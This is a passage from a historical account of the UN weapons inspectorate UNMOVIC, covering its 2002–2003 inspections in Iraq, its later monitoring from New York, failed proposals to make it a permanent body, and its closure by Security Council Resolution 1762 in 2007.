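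Some gaps mattered less than their size suggested. Iraq had declared about 19,000 litres of botulinum toxin, and UNSCOM thought it could have made at least twice as much. UNMOVIC's analysts judged that any toxin left from 1991 would have lost most or all of its potency by 2003. They kept the issue open mainly because any time the fermenters had not spent producing botulinum toxin could have been spent producing anthrax.

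Physical evidence could narrow gaps in Iraq's account of its weapons. In February Iraq began digging up a site where it said it had destroyed 157 R-400 bombs designed to carry biological agents. The excavations accounted for 104 bombs, and UNSCOM had dug up 24 earlier, which left 29 missing. The liquid in two of the bombs tested positive for anthrax. These finds supported much of Iraq's account, but counting the bombs in a pit could not establish how many Iraq had made.

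Iraq still argued that it should get the benefit of the doubt, and Blix still thought that it should have documents, such as budgets and import papers, to prove its case. When Iraq produced lists of the people who had taken part in the 1991 destruction, he reasonably wondered how it could know the names but have no record of the quantities. But a state that had destroyed both its weapons and its records, as Iraq said it had, might be unable to prove this, and Blix acknowledged on 14 February that providing evidence might not always be easy.

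### Sites named by intelligence services

About a dozen countries gave UNMOVIC information. Blix said in June 2003 that his teams had visited many sites on the advice of intelligence services. They had found something at only three, and none of it had to do with weapons of mass destruction.

At one of the three sites, a scientist's home, inspectors found about 3,000 pages of documents, many of them on using lasers to enrich uranium. Blix suspected at first that Iraq was hiding papers in private houses. Iraq said scientists sometimes took work home. Inspectors never found a second such collection, and in June Blix still thought either explanation possible. Other tips led to conventional munitions. Blix found even these tips useful, because they showed that Iraq moved ordinary weapons around the country and that a convoy was not necessarily carrying banned ones.

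Several governments had described mobile factories for biological agents, each made up of about three large trucks carrying fermenters, mixing tanks and storage equipment. The reports were fairly consistent, but UNMOVIC could not speak to their sources. Inspectors found food-testing laboratories, workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment, but no weapons plant. They also checked reports of underground facilities, including one beneath a Baghdad hospital, and found nothing of interest at the sites they could locate. UNMOVIC's analysts did not dismiss either claim, because Iraq could have taken a mobile plant apart and inspectors could have missed a hidden entrance.

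On 5 February the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented American intelligence to the Council, including satellite images that he said showed Iraq clearing a munitions depot before an inspection. Blix responded on 14 February, commenting only on the depot case. He said that the two images were taken several weeks apart and that Iraq would have expected inspectors to visit the depot because it was a declared site. He concluded that the movement of munitions could "just as easily have been a routine activity".

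UNMOVIC visited many of the suggested sites without finding weapons. This was stronger evidence than a few visits would have provided, because Iraq would have needed repeated warnings to move weapons in time, and inspectors saw no convincing sign of any. The results should have reduced confidence in the intelligence as well as expectations of finding weapons. Blix drew part of this conclusion in June, when he said the affair showed the need for prudence with defectors' reports.

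### Three reports to a divided Council

On 9 January Blix told the Council that if he had found a "smoking gun", he would have reported it. Cortright, Millar and colleagues (2003) quoted the remark in *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq*, where they stressed that the inspectors had unfettered access and had found no weapons.

Blix's report of 27 January was the harshest of the three. He distinguished cooperation on "process", such as opening doors and helping UNMOVIC set up its offices, from cooperation on "substance", which meant producing banned items or evidence that they were gone. Iraq had done rather well on process but not on substance. Its declaration of 7 December ran to some 12,000 pages, but it consisted mostly of reprints and settled none of the old questions. Blix said Iraq still did not appear to have genuinely accepted that it had to disarm.

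This judgement suited governments that thought inspections could not succeed. Iraq's ambassador, Mohammed al-Douri, responded the same day that Iraq had "actively cooperated" and had opened "all doors", according to the Acronym Institute's *UNMOVIC/IAEA Report to UN Security Council*. Blix had already told the Council that opening doors was not enough.

On 14 February Blix was more encouraging. He reported the experts' finding against the Al Samoud 2, but also welcomed a list of 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991, and two Iraqi commissions that would search for banned items and documents. He said disarmament through inspection could still be quick if Iraq cooperated fully. He also listed new aircraft and offices, which fitted the argument France had already made in a paper proposing stronger inspections.

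At the end of February, both sides of the debate over Iraq could quote Blix on the same day. Reuters' *Latest on Iraqi Letter Agreeing to Destroy Al-Samoud 2 Missiles* (2003) reported that he welcomed Iraq's decision to destroy the missiles as active cooperation. His written report, which he finished before Iraq destroyed any of them, reached the Council at about the same time and described the results of disarmament as "very limited so far".

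On 7 March, in his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003), Blix said that Iraq had taken more and more initiatives since the end of January. He called them "active", or even "proactive", but said they could not count as "immediate" cooperation because they came three or four months after Resolution 1441. He estimated that resolving the key remaining tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months", even if Iraq helped.

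At the same meeting Britain and the United States proposed giving Iraq until 17 March to prove that it was disarming, according to Dawn's *Six more missiles destroyed*. That deadline was ten days away, which was incompatible with Blix's estimate. Both camps could cite his reports accurately, since Iraq had been slow and was now doing more. The reports could not settle how long the Council should wait, because that was a political question.

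### How the redesign held up

Iraq never refused UNMOVIC entry to any site, including presidential palaces and private homes, whereas it had often refused UNSCOM. Blix thought the difference "may well be due to the strong outside pressure". American and British forces were gathering in the region, and Iraq had good reason to avoid a confrontation over access. The inspections of 2002–2003 therefore provide little evidence about whether a more independent inspectorate would have got in without that threat.

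UNMOVIC seems to have kept its destinations secret. After some 550 inspections, its teams had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where they were going. A well-run leak might have left no trace, but UNSCOM's inspectors had at times caught Iraqis burning papers or removing equipment, and the quarterly report describes nothing similar.

UNMOVIC also kept to its rule of employing its own inspectors, but Iraq still accused them of asking questions for intelligence services. After five inspectors went sightseeing at a mosque, Iraq protested that they had carried out an unannounced inspection and asked irrelevant questions. Blix agreed that the questions had nothing to do with weapons. But Iraq had no equivalent of the eavesdropping scandal to cite, and its complaints had little effect on UNMOVIC's standing.

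The aircraft were an exception, because UNMOVIC still depended on governments for high-altitude photography. The United States flew the U-2 on its behalf while preparing to invade Iraq. Iraq at first refused to guarantee the plane's safety unless UNMOVIC met conditions that went beyond Resolution 1441 and earlier practice. It gave way on 10 February, and the U-2 first flew a week later. A French Mirage followed on 26 February. UNMOVIC therefore worked without either aircraft for most of its time in Iraq, though they completed 16 missions before the withdrawal. Adding the French aircraft and planning to use Russian and German ones made UNMOVIC less dependent on the United States, but it still relied on governments for planes.

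Interviews went worse than any other part of the inspections. Nobody initially accepted any of UNMOVIC's first 28 requests for private interviews in Baghdad. Some people insisted on bringing an official or a tape recorder, and Blix suspected that they wanted proof that they had said nothing the authorities would dislike. In one case described by the IAEA (2003), a man arrived with a companion he wanted in the room, and the inspectors called off the interview. Three people agreed just before Blix visited Baghdad in February, and more agreed as war approached. By 17 March UNMOVIC had held 14 of the 54 private interviews it had requested.

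Even those 14 people had to go on living under Saddam Hussein afterwards, and the inspectors' UN contracts gave frightened scientists no protection. UNMOVIC had the right to interview people abroad, and on 7 March Blix said he would soon ask for such interviews, but none took place.

### Complaints from Washington and London

The best-founded American complaint was that Blix did not take scientists out of Iraq to be interviewed. Findlay called this UNMOVIC's one possible failure to fulfil its mandate, though he found Blix's reluctance understandable and doubted that the interviews would have produced much. Witnesses would probably have been too afraid of the regime to say anything useful, even abroad. But UNMOVIC did not test interviews abroad, and Blix himself said on 7 March that conditions free of undue influence were hard to achieve inside Iraq.

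Newspapers also reported that senior members of the Bush administration thought Blix had been too soft on Iraq. Negroponte denied any personal animosity and praised Blix's professionalism, according to RFE/RL. Some media reports suggested that Blix was withholding evidence. Blix replied in June that nobody had made that charge in the Council and that senior American officials had been supportive in their dealings with him. He attributed the stories to "spins that came at a lower level". This may have been true of his own meetings, but he had reason to be tactful because UNMOVIC still needed the cooperation of the governments he was describing.

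Britain and the United States objected mainly to the time inspections would take. Both governments wanted Iraq to make a clear decision to disarm, and they believed it had already had the final opportunity offered by Resolution 1441. Blix's reports supported them on one point, because Iraq had begun several useful steps only in mid-January or later. He later commented that American patience seemed to run out at about the time Iraq became more active. He did not claim that one had caused the other, and supposed that Iraq had hurried because it felt time running out.

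UNMOVIC also complained that governments that were certain Iraq had weapons could not tell it where to find them. Blix said the supply of intelligence improved after Resolution 1441, and from about January he objected to the quality of the suggested sites rather than their number. Findlay wrote that the United States had failed to provide timely and reliable intelligence and that, as it turned out, no such intelligence existed.

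### A work programme for an inspection that was ending

While the teams were in the field, the analysts in New York finished the inventory of unresolved disarmament issues they had begun in 2000. They grouped about 100 issues into 29 clusters: five on missiles, six on munitions, seven on chemical weapons and 11 on biological weapons. For each cluster they set out Iraq's account, UNSCOM's findings and their own assessment, then listed steps Iraq could take to help resolve the issues. On Scud missiles, for instance, they asked for the remains of seven engines that Iraq said it had built for training and then destroyed, and for two reports that the commander of its missile force had written in 1991.

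These lists were meant to protect Iraq as well as press it. The Council had required each task to be "clearly defined and precise", and UNMOVIC's analysts took this as a safeguard against new demands once Iraq had met the old ones. They admitted that it was often hard to specify every way Iraq could settle an issue. Even so, Iraq now had a far more detailed account of what the inspectors wanted than at any time since 1998. Blix offered the study to Council members on 7 March, ten days before the inspections ended.

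UNMOVIC selected 12 key tasks from the 29 clusters for the draft work programme that Resolution 1284 required. The deadline was 27 March, which implies that UNMOVIC counted the 60 days from late January, not from the first inspection. This would have settled in practice the old argument about when the 60 days began. But the next step, a 120-day test of Iraq's cooperation, could begin only after the reinforced monitoring system was fully operational, and many of its cameras were still in Cyprus. Even if everything had been ready on 27 March, the Council could not have considered suspending sanctions before late July.

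The inspections ended over a few days. On 16 March UNMOVIC withdrew five of its eight helicopters because insurers had cancelled their cover, according to Dawn's *Baghdad destroys more missiles* (2003). On 17 March its teams supervised the destruction of two more missiles and held the fourteenth private interview. Blix gave the Council the draft work programme that day, and had to order his staff out after Annan decided to withdraw all UN personnel from Iraq. The staff flew to Cyprus on 18 March, with Iraq's full cooperation.

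Blix formally presented the programme on 19 March, the day the war began. He told Council members that it seemed to have "only limited practical relevance in the current situation" (text accompanying his *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*, 2003). The Council took no decision on it.

More time would not necessarily have ended the dispute. Blix thought in June that interviews had been the most promising way forward, but that many items might still have remained unaccounted for. Governments would then have disagreed about whether to wait longer. He thought the realistic alternative to war was continued containment, with inspectors staying in Iraq to discourage any new programme, though he admitted that the Council might have tired of it.

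### Comparison with the Iraq Survey Group

The Iraq Survey Group, which took up the search after the invasion, had about 1,400 people, roughly 14 times UNMOVIC's peak number of inspectors. According to Findlay, it had relatively free access to Iraq for more than six times as long as UNMOVIC. In its comprehensive report of September 2004, the Group concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and found no evidence that Iraq had revived the banned programmes.

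Perricos told the Council that this corresponded to UNMOVIC's findings of 2003. The two are consistent, but the Survey Group went further. It said that the stocks did not exist, whereas UNMOVIC had reported that it found no evidence of continuing programmes or significant stocks, and that its long list of unresolved issues was no shorter than before. Findlay's claim that UNMOVIC "succeeded in verifying" Iraq's disarmament is therefore too strong. UNMOVIC had good grounds for doubting that Iraq had large active programmes, but in March 2003 it could not have certified that Iraq had disarmed, and it did not try to.

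Ekéus simplified in the opposite direction when he wrote in SIPRI's *The United Nations Special Commission and the Iraq Action Team* that UNMOVIC "had no prohibited items to look for". That was true of the alleged stockpiles, but the Al Samoud 2 missile was prohibited. UNMOVIC (2004) found that the Survey Group's evidence on missile imports closely matched its own. The two bodies also reached similar conclusions about the chemical industry, parts of which Iraq could have adapted to make weapons.

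The Survey Group could learn things that UNMOVIC could not, because witnesses had less reason to fear Saddam's fallen government and the Americans held many of the officials and documents. Its main conclusion is also more credible because it embarrassed the governments that had sent the group. But war and widespread looting had disturbed many sites before the group arrived. UNMOVIC had seen those sites intact and in use, with Iraqi staff there to answer questions. The Survey Group never gave UNMOVIC its interview records, site reports or supporting documents, so UN analysts could compare conclusions but could not check the evidence.

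The Survey Group's report also cannot show how good UNMOVIC would have been at finding a well-hidden weapon. If Iraq had no stockpiles, even a careless inspectorate would have found none. Better evidence of UNMOVIC's competence is its work on things that existed, such as the missiles it assessed and the excavated bombs, and its refusal to claim that gaps in the accounts meant Iraq had weapons.

The Survey Group reported that Iraqis had dumped large quantities of liquid anthrax in an area of Baghdad in 1991, which supported at least part of Iraq's account of destroying the agent. But the Group did not establish whether they had killed the bacteria first, and UNMOVIC warned that the strain might still be recoverable from the soil.

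## Four years without access and the attempt to make UNMOVIC permanent, 2003–2007

UNMOVIC lasted more than four years after its inspectors flew out of Baghdad, but it never inspected another site in Iraq. The governments that occupied the country would not let it back in, and they could not close it without support from the rest of the Security Council. Meanwhile, several other governments tried to make it a permanent inspectorate that could work anywhere in the world.

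### Why UNMOVIC outlived the war

A week into the war, Albright and Hinderstein (2003), in *Internationalizing the Search for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, accepted that the United States would run the first search for weapons. They wanted Washington to bring in UNMOVIC and the IAEA gradually, then leave long-term monitoring to the Security Council. They argued that the search would be more credible if experienced inspectors from many countries took part. Those inspectors also knew Iraq's weapons scientists, its factories and the way it coded its documents.

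The American government disagreed. According to the Iraq Inquiry, John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, told Greenstock on 22 April that UNMOVIC "should be left on the backburner". Bolton expected the issue to fade as the coalition made discoveries. Greenstock replied that Britain was less nervous about involving UNMOVIC but would "not force the issue". At the Council that day, Blix conceded that civilian inspectors could not yet work in Iraq. He offered to adapt UNMOVIC's work programme to include checking the coalition's finds, supervising the destruction of any weapons and monitoring Iraq in the long term. Almost every member accepted that UNMOVIC needed to go back, but none pressed the United States hard.

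The Council had tied the end of sanctions to disarmament, which gave its members some leverage. In May several of them objected to lifting sanctions for good before UN inspectors had certified that Iraq was free of banned weapons. The Acronym Institute recorded that Powell refused to compromise, and on 22 May the Council adopted Resolution 1483 with 14 votes. The resolution lifted the civilian sanctions without any finding from the inspectors. On UNMOVIC's mandate, the Council said only that it intended to revisit it, without setting a date. It repeated that intention in Resolution 1546 in June 2004, shortly before the occupation formally ended, again without a date.

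Resolution 1483, adopted in May 2003, left UNMOVIC's legal position much as it was but made UNMOVIC far less important. Since 1991, governments had cared about the inspectors' findings largely because Iraq's income depended on them. After the resolution, Iraq's trade no longer depended on UNMOVIC's findings.

The IAEA fared slightly better than UNMOVIC. Both lost the access that the UN Security Council had given them, but the IAEA also had an agreement with Iraq under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while UNMOVIC had no treaty to rely on. Under that agreement, IAEA staff checked the nuclear material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, every year from 2003 to 2006, as the agency's representative told the Council in 2007. The Acronym Institute reported that even there, Washington wanted to avoid the appearance that UN inspections had resumed.

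UNMOVIC survived because the Council had created it without an expiry date. Only a new Council decision could end it, and any permanent member could veto that decision. Findlay (2004), in *Preserving UNMOVIC*, thought France and Britain were unlikely to accept outright abolition. The United States, however, could veto any new mandate. A shortage of money did not force a decision either, because the UN paid for UNMOVIC from Iraqi oil revenue it already held. Findlay could not tell when that money would run out.

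### Monitoring from New York

Perricos ran UNMOVIC as acting chairman from mid-2003 until it closed. Resolution 1284 still required him to report every three months, and UNMOVIC submitted 16 quarterly reports after Blix's last one. In early 2004 it had 51 weapons experts and support staff in New York. By 2005, Findlay wrote in Arms Control Today, it had 60 staff there, a few local employees in Baghdad and a budget of about $12 million a year. The year of inspections had cost about $80 million, a quarter of it for renting aircraft, according to Rosenberg (2004) in *Enforcing WMD Treaties*.

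UNMOVIC also kept its roster ready. Rosenberg, who chaired a group of American scientists concerned with biological and chemical weapons, reported that about 25 inspectors could leave within 24 hours and another 370 people within a week or two. UNMOVIC continued its training courses too. The last one, on petrochemical technology, took place in Qatar in June 2007 and finished a week before the Council abolished UNMOVIC. It was the first course UNMOVIC had held in the Middle East.

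Most of what UNMOVIC learned about Iraq in these years came from satellite images. Cleminson (2007), in *International Verification of WMD Proliferation*, gives the example of Muthanna, where Iraq had made most of its chemical weapons and UNSCOM had later destroyed them. In 1994 UNSCOM and Iraq sealed the bunkers there that held dangerous remains. Coalition forces left Muthanna unguarded in 2003, looters stripped it, and somebody broke the seals. UNMOVIC's analysts could see new sheds, fencing and possible containers beside a bunker that had been empty in March 2003, and farmers cultivating land that might be contaminated. They could not see into the bunkers, and in 2007 Perricos told the Council that UNMOVIC no longer knew what was in them.

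UNMOVIC had also lost track of much of the equipment it had once monitored. Perricos reported that more than 7,900 dual-use items had been at known sites in March 2003, and that he no longer knew where they were, apart from a few that had turned up outside Iraq. The Al Samoud 2 missiles and engines that Iraq had not destroyed before the war were also unaccounted for. None of this showed that anyone was making weapons, and looters may well have sold much of the equipment for scrap or ordinary use. Still, inspectors had known where these items were until the invasion, and governments had justified invading partly by the danger of such equipment in Iraqi hands.

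By 2007 Perricos was more worried about armed groups than about the Iraqi state. Insurgents had reportedly combined explosives with chlorine, an industrial chemical that the UN had previously monitored in Iraq. In response, UNMOVIC studied the risks from small quantities of chemical and biological agents. It also gave Iraq's new government information for the declaration that the government would have to submit to the OPCW after joining the treaty banning chemical weapons.

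### The compendium and its lessons

UNMOVIC's largest project in these years was a compendium, begun in 2005, on the history of Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes and the UN's efforts to uncover them. It first released a shorter version, the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), because the full text contained information that could help others make weapons. An edited version of the full text, more than 1,000 pages long, went online on 27 June 2007. The editors had removed sensitive technical details and the names of foreign companies, banks, countries and individuals. Leaving out the names protected suppliers who had cooperated, but made it harder for outsiders to study Iraq's purchasing.

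The inspectors opened their chapter of lessons by warning that the Council had imposed the inspections after a war, and that the right to go anywhere at any time was unlikely to be a model for other cases. Their first lesson was that an inspectorate needs the united support of the Council's permanent members, because the inspected state will exploit any split among them. The inspectors thought it better to set up inspections in a cooperative atmosphere than under threat of attack, but they still wanted military, economic and political pressure behind the inspections.

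The UNMOVIC inspectors also wanted mandates that were as specific as possible and that the Council could adjust as circumstances changed. In 1991 the Council had given UNSCOM sweeping access while promising to respect Iraq's sovereignty, and UNSCOM and Iraq spent years arguing over what this meant for palaces, security offices and depots of conventional weapons. The UNMOVIC inspectors admitted that chief inspectors had sometimes disagreed about how far to pursue factories with only distant links to banned weapons, and thought headquarters should set those limits.

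Perhaps the inspectors' most striking lesson was that "proving the negative is a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections." Blix had insisted that Iraq supply evidence that its weapons were gone. The inspectors did not abandon that demand, but they now acknowledged that a state might be unable to meet it. By mid-2007 they believed that much of what Iraq had declared after 1995 was accurate. One exception was its account of where it had destroyed its biological agent. Iraqi scientists revealed the actual location only in 2004, to the Iraq Survey Group. Iraq's earlier lies had made its later, mostly truthful accounts very hard to believe.

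The compendium is most useful on the detection of hidden work. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005) describes the case of VX, a nerve agent. In 1991 Iraq admitted only to laboratory research on it. UNSCOM had evidence of much more by 1995, and the following year Iraq declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes. It took several methods to establish the whole case. Import records showed large purchases of ingredients, which former suppliers helped to confirm. Documents and interviews exposed gaps in Iraq's story, defectors described work on weapons, and chemical traces confirmed that VX had been present.

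Inspectors found those traces on production equipment only in 1997, six years after the first inspections. They concluded that sampling should be routine from the start, and that they should keep part of each sample for 15 years in case laboratory methods improved. Samples from 1991, which disinfectant had made difficult to analyse, later tested positive for Iraq's anthrax strain. UNMOVIC's rules called for splitting each sample into four parts where possible, with two for independent laboratories, one for Iraq and one in reserve. Giving Iraq a part answered its old complaint that it could not check UNSCOM's results.

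Other lessons were more mundane. Inspectors had asked vague questions in interviews, hoping for a revealing answer, and colleagues in the same room had disagreed about what the witness meant. Translators disagreed about documents. UNSCOM's early teams had included a professional photographer, but later teams left photography to inspectors, and some of their pictures were too badly focused or labelled to use. Both inspectorates had demanded data from Iraq that they never analysed.

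Neither organisation set up a proper registry at the start, because in 1991 people expected the work to take about a year. As a result, documents were mislaid, lost or stolen. Staff also had to finish classifying the papers years later. The inspectors advised deciding how to receive, store, retrieve and archive material before any of it arrived.

The authors had weaker support for their conclusion that a heavily guarded weapons programme could not be completely hidden from an effective inspectorate. They were generalising from one country, where inspectors had needed four years to force an admission about biological weapons. Their claim that inspections deterred Iraq has better support. Hussein Kamel and other senior Iraqis had said so in interviews, and Iraq returned to banned missile work only after inspectors left in 1998.

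### Proposals for a permanent inspectorate

In April 2003 Greenstock suggested to Bolton that international verification could be useful elsewhere if it came out of the Iraq affair stronger. In October a Swedish diplomat, Elisabet Borsiin Bonnier, suggested to the UN's disarmament committee that UNMOVIC become either a permanent part of the UN Secretariat or a permanent organ of the Security Council. The following month the Associated Press reported that Britain and France wanted a standing agency to investigate biological weapons and missiles worldwide. Russia, Canada and the European Union were helping with the plan, which might involve a new name and a move to Vienna. According to Rosenberg, France and Sweden had led the effort and Britain joined later.

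They concentrated on biological weapons and missiles because no other international body inspected them. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectorate, and negotiations to add inspections had collapsed in 2001. The Secretary-General could investigate reports of the use of biological weapons but not of their production, and he would have had to assemble a team from experts whom governments offered. Rosenberg expected such a team to be slow and open to suspicions of bias. UNMOVIC trained its inspectors and hired them on UN contracts to avoid these faults.

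Findlay compared three institutional options. The table combines his analysis with staffing estimates from Rosenberg and Cleminson.

| | Unit in the UN Secretariat | UNMOVIC with a new mandate | New agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A Council decision on UNMOVIC; existing powers cover only alleged use of chemical or biological weapons | A new Council resolution | A founding decision, plus a Council decision on UNMOVIC |
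| Funding | The UN budget, which the General Assembly controls | Contributions from all UN members, or an endowment | The same choices as for UNMOVIC |
| Independence | Under the Secretary-General | Answerable to the Council, with its own staff | Would depend on its founding terms |
| Size | Small, supported by a roster | From about 50 to 276 core staff | Similar to a permanent UNMOVIC |

A Secretariat unit would have given the UN's small disarmament department practical work. But Findlay feared that the General Assembly's finance committees would cut its budget, and that the IAEA would hesitate to share sensitive information with it. He also thought that new powers to investigate weapons could lead major governments to lose trust in the Secretary-General, as they had in Dag Hammarskjöld when he directed the UN operation in the Congo in the 1960s.

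Findlay preferred to keep UNMOVIC's name and structure and widen its mandate. A new agency would have raised many of the same problems, and the Council had given UNMOVIC a name that did not mention Iraq. He proposed an endowment from wealthy governments and private foundations to keep it out of the General Assembly's budget process. Rosenberg also wanted the body to answer to the Council, which had the power to enforce its findings. She admitted that this would let the five permanent members protect themselves and their allies with a veto, but she expected them to do so wherever the body was placed.

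The staffing estimates differed widely. Rosenberg thought 30–35 inspectors and technical experts would be enough, with fewer than 20 support staff. Cleminson, a Canadian who sat on UNMOVIC's College of Commissioners, had proposed a core of 276. Findlay doubted that governments would keep funding a large organisation, and favoured a small core backed by a roster and outside laboratories.

In *Building on the Experience*, Taylor (2004), a former UNSCOM chief inspector, proposed something more modest: a small standing unit for the Secretary-General that would act only in special cases mandated by the Council. He warned against treating the unit as a substitute for the inspections that the biological weapons treaty lacks.

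Missiles were the weakest part of the British and French plan. The biological weapons treaty at least lets a member state take a suspected violation to the Security Council and obliges other members to cooperate with an investigation. No worldwide treaty limited the range of ballistic missiles, and the Council had imposed the 150 km limit on Iraq alone. A permanent missile inspectorate would therefore have had no rule to apply to other countries unless the Council made one for each.

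None of the three options would have solved the problem of access either. Rosenberg asked what would happen if a state refused to admit inspectors and faced no threat of force. She could only answer that a refusal would deepen suspicion and that what happened next would depend on the Council. UNMOVIC had faced this problem until the autumn of 2002.

Support continued nonetheless. According to Cleminson, Canada told the UN in 2005 that an inspection capacity was hard to build quickly and that governments should be cautious about abandoning one. The German parliament called for a standby capacity to inspect biological and missile programmes. In 2006 an international commission led by Blix recommended a specialist unit modelled on UNMOVIC. Many of the most detailed arguments came from people who had worked for one of the inspectorates. They had reason to value what they had built, but they also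 knew better than most how long it had taken to build.

### The case against

American officials said they would not formally discuss UNMOVIC until the United States had finished its own search of Iraq. In public, Negroponte ruled nothing in or out. The Associated Press, citing diplomats and UN officials, reported that Washington opposed a permanent body. The agency suggested that supporting one would be embarrassing after the Bush administration had criticised inspectors for failing to find weapons that its own teams could not find either. This explanation is plausible, but it came from the agency, not from an American official.

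Pakistan and Syria, both on the Council in 2003, argued that UNMOVIC existed to deal with Iraq and should now close. Both had weapons programmes that worried other governments, so they may also have feared becoming its next targets. Findlay expected developing countries to resist paying for inspections that might be used against them, or that seemed a luxury compared with development. Even a government with nothing to hide could object to an inspectorate that the permanent members could send to other countries but keep out of their own.

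The supporters had worries too. France feared that training inspectors from many countries could spread knowledge of how to make weapons, a concern that would have made it harder to recruit as broadly as UNMOVIC had. The OPCW already employed chemical inspectors, and nobody wanted to duplicate them. But Rosenberg pointed out that the OPCW's member states would have to approve any work outside the chemical weapons treaty, and she was not sure they would.

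The objection that a permanent body would cost too much is harder to assess. UNMOVIC's $12 million a year was small compared with the $600 million that the Bush administration requested in October 2003 for up to eight more months of searching in Iraq. Rosenberg argued that sharing such work would serve American interests, especially because American intelligence had relied heavily on UN inspectors before 1998. But Iraq had paid for UNMOVIC, and other governments would have to pay for a permanent body. A full year of inspections could also cost several times as much as keeping the staff in New York.

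### Why the Council adopted none of the proposals

The United States refused for nearly two years to discuss UNMOVIC's future. It then quietly opened talks on ending the inspectors' work, probably in 2005, according to an Associated Press report quoted on Arms Control Wonk, a weapons policy blog. Perricos repeatedly asked the Council to revisit the mandate, but in early 2007 Cleminson noted that the Council still had not done so.

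American opposition was very likely decisive, though this is an inference. The United States never had to veto a permanent body, but every version of the plan required a Council decision on UNMOVIC, and diplomats knew they needed Washington's consent. The other objections might also have defeated the plan. Negotiations never got far enough for governments to have to say how much they would pay or whether they would accept inspections themselves.

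Britain's role is less clear. It helped to draft the plan, but Greenstock had said at the start that Britain would not force the issue. In June 2007 it joined the United States in sponsoring the resolution that closed UNMOVIC. Britain probably did not want another public quarrel with its ally over Iraq, though none of its representatives gave that as the reason.

In the cable *Security Council Votes to Terminate UNMOVIC* (July 2007), the US Mission to the UN wrote that members had agreed for at least two years that UNMOVIC had no further role in Iraq, and blamed Perricos for lobbying to keep his organisation alive. But Findlay had reported in 2005 that France and Russia were still making proposals, some to let UNMOVIC make a final judgement on Iraq and others to preserve its expertise for wider use. Members could also agree that UNMOVIC had finished in Iraq and still want its inspectors for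 other countries.

The delay weakened the case for keeping UNMOVIC. In 2003 its supporters could argue that the inspectors should return to Iraq and complete their task. By 2005 Iraq had an elected government that wanted UNMOVIC closed, partly to recover the Iraqi oil money that funded the commission. Governments that still hoped to keep the inspectors together had to explain why Iraq should go on paying the inspectors' salaries.

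## The closure of UNMOVIC and the sealing of its archives, 2007–2008

Iraq first asked the Security Council in March 2005 to end the inspectors' mandate. Its prime minister repeated the request in November 2006, and its foreign minister, Hoshyar Zebari, did so again in April 2007. By then many Council members favoured closing UNMOVIC in principle, but they had long disagreed about how to do it.

Security Council Report's *Iraq (UNMOVIC)* (2008), a briefing by an independent organisation that follows the Council, describes several disputes behind the delay. Some members had not wanted to give up international oversight until Iraq had a legitimate government that could offer guarantees. Members also disagreed about whose account of Iraq's weapons to rely on. The United States and Britain wanted the closing resolution to cite the Iraq Survey Group's findings, known as the Duelfer report. Charles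 Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, had led the Group. Russia doubted the report because UNMOVIC had never seen its background material, and wanted UNMOVIC to write its own final report.

Neither side got quite what it wanted. The sponsors left the Duelfer report out of the resolution's text, but the American and British foreign ministers recommended the report to the Council in an annexed letter. The Council heard spoken summaries from Perricos and a representative of the IAEA instead of receiving a final report from UNMOVIC. The US Mission's cable on the vote, republished by the New Zealand news site Scoop, described the briefings as a response to a Russian request and "a vehicle to finally terminate UNMOVIC" without a written report.

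### What the Council ended and what it left in force

The Council adopted Resolution 1762 under Chapter VII on 29 June 2007. The United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors’ Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007) contains the full text of the resolution's seven operative paragraphs.

In paragraph 1, the Council "immediately" ended the mandates it had given UNMOVIC and the IAEA in its resolutions on Iraq. It explained in the preamble that their work was "no longer necessary to verify Iraqi compliance". The Council made no finding anywhere in the resolution on whether Iraq had complied.

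Paragraph 2 kept Iraq's disarmament obligations in force. The Council also urged Iraq to honour an article of its 2005 constitution that renounced nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to join the relevant treaties. In paragraph 3 it invited Iraq to report within a year, in particular on joining the treaty that bans chemical weapons and on accepting an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access than its ordinary inspections do. Iraq was also to report on the controls that its own National Monitoring Directorate would run over dual-use goods.

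After the vote, the checks on Iraq depended on the type of weapon. The IAEA could still inspect nuclear material under its agreement with Iraq, and the OPCW would be able to inspect chemical plants once Iraq had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Nobody had a standing right to check for biological weapons or long-range missiles, although the Council had just reaffirmed that Iraq must have neither.

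Paragraph 4 only "takes note" of the two spoken briefings, wording that committed no member to agreeing with them. In paragraph 5 the Council asked the Secretary-General to find a suitable place for UNMOVIC's archives and other property, to keep weapons-related information and anything governments had supplied in confidence "under strict control", and to report back within three months.

Paragraph 6 gave him the same three months to return UNMOVIC's uncommitted money to Iraq through the Development Fund for Iraq, which held the country's oil revenue. Governments that had helped pay for the early inspections could first ask for their contributions back. Paragraph 7 kept the subject on the Council's agenda.

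On 29 May 2008, a month before the one-year period ended, Iraq answered the invitation in paragraph 3 with a letter about its steps to join the OPCW and sign the Additional Protocol.

### What Perricos could not resolve

Perricos gave his last briefing on his last working day, just before the vote. He told the Council that he had reviewed each unresolved disarmament issue to see whether anything learned since March 2003 helped to settle it and whether it still posed a threat. An agent that had decayed, for example, mattered less than one that might still be potent. He had presented his conclusions to the College of Commissioners in May but did not go through them for the Council because, he said, they were too technical. He did say that issues "of certain concern" remained in every field UNMOVIC covered.

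According to the record of the UN Security Council, Perricos thought inspectors could have resolved some of these issues by taking samples, interviewing people and reading the documents that the Iraq Survey Group held, but that others would have stayed open. He was also worried because some Iraqi scientists remembered how to make the weapons, and the methods might also survive in what inspectors called "cookbooks", papers describing production step by step. UNMOVIC could not promise that it held every copy or that Iraq had destroyed the rest.

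Perricos said that the outstanding issues could not be resolved "under the present circumstances" and had therefore become part of the residue of uncertainty, which the Council had to decide whether to accept. The Amorim panel and Blix had both taken this position, but they had assumed that inspectors would stay to watch for new weapons. Perricos reminded members that the Council had planned for such monitoring in 1991 and had not expected Iraq's national institutions to do it themselves. With Resolution 1762, the Council accepted the remaining uncertainty and ended the monitoring.

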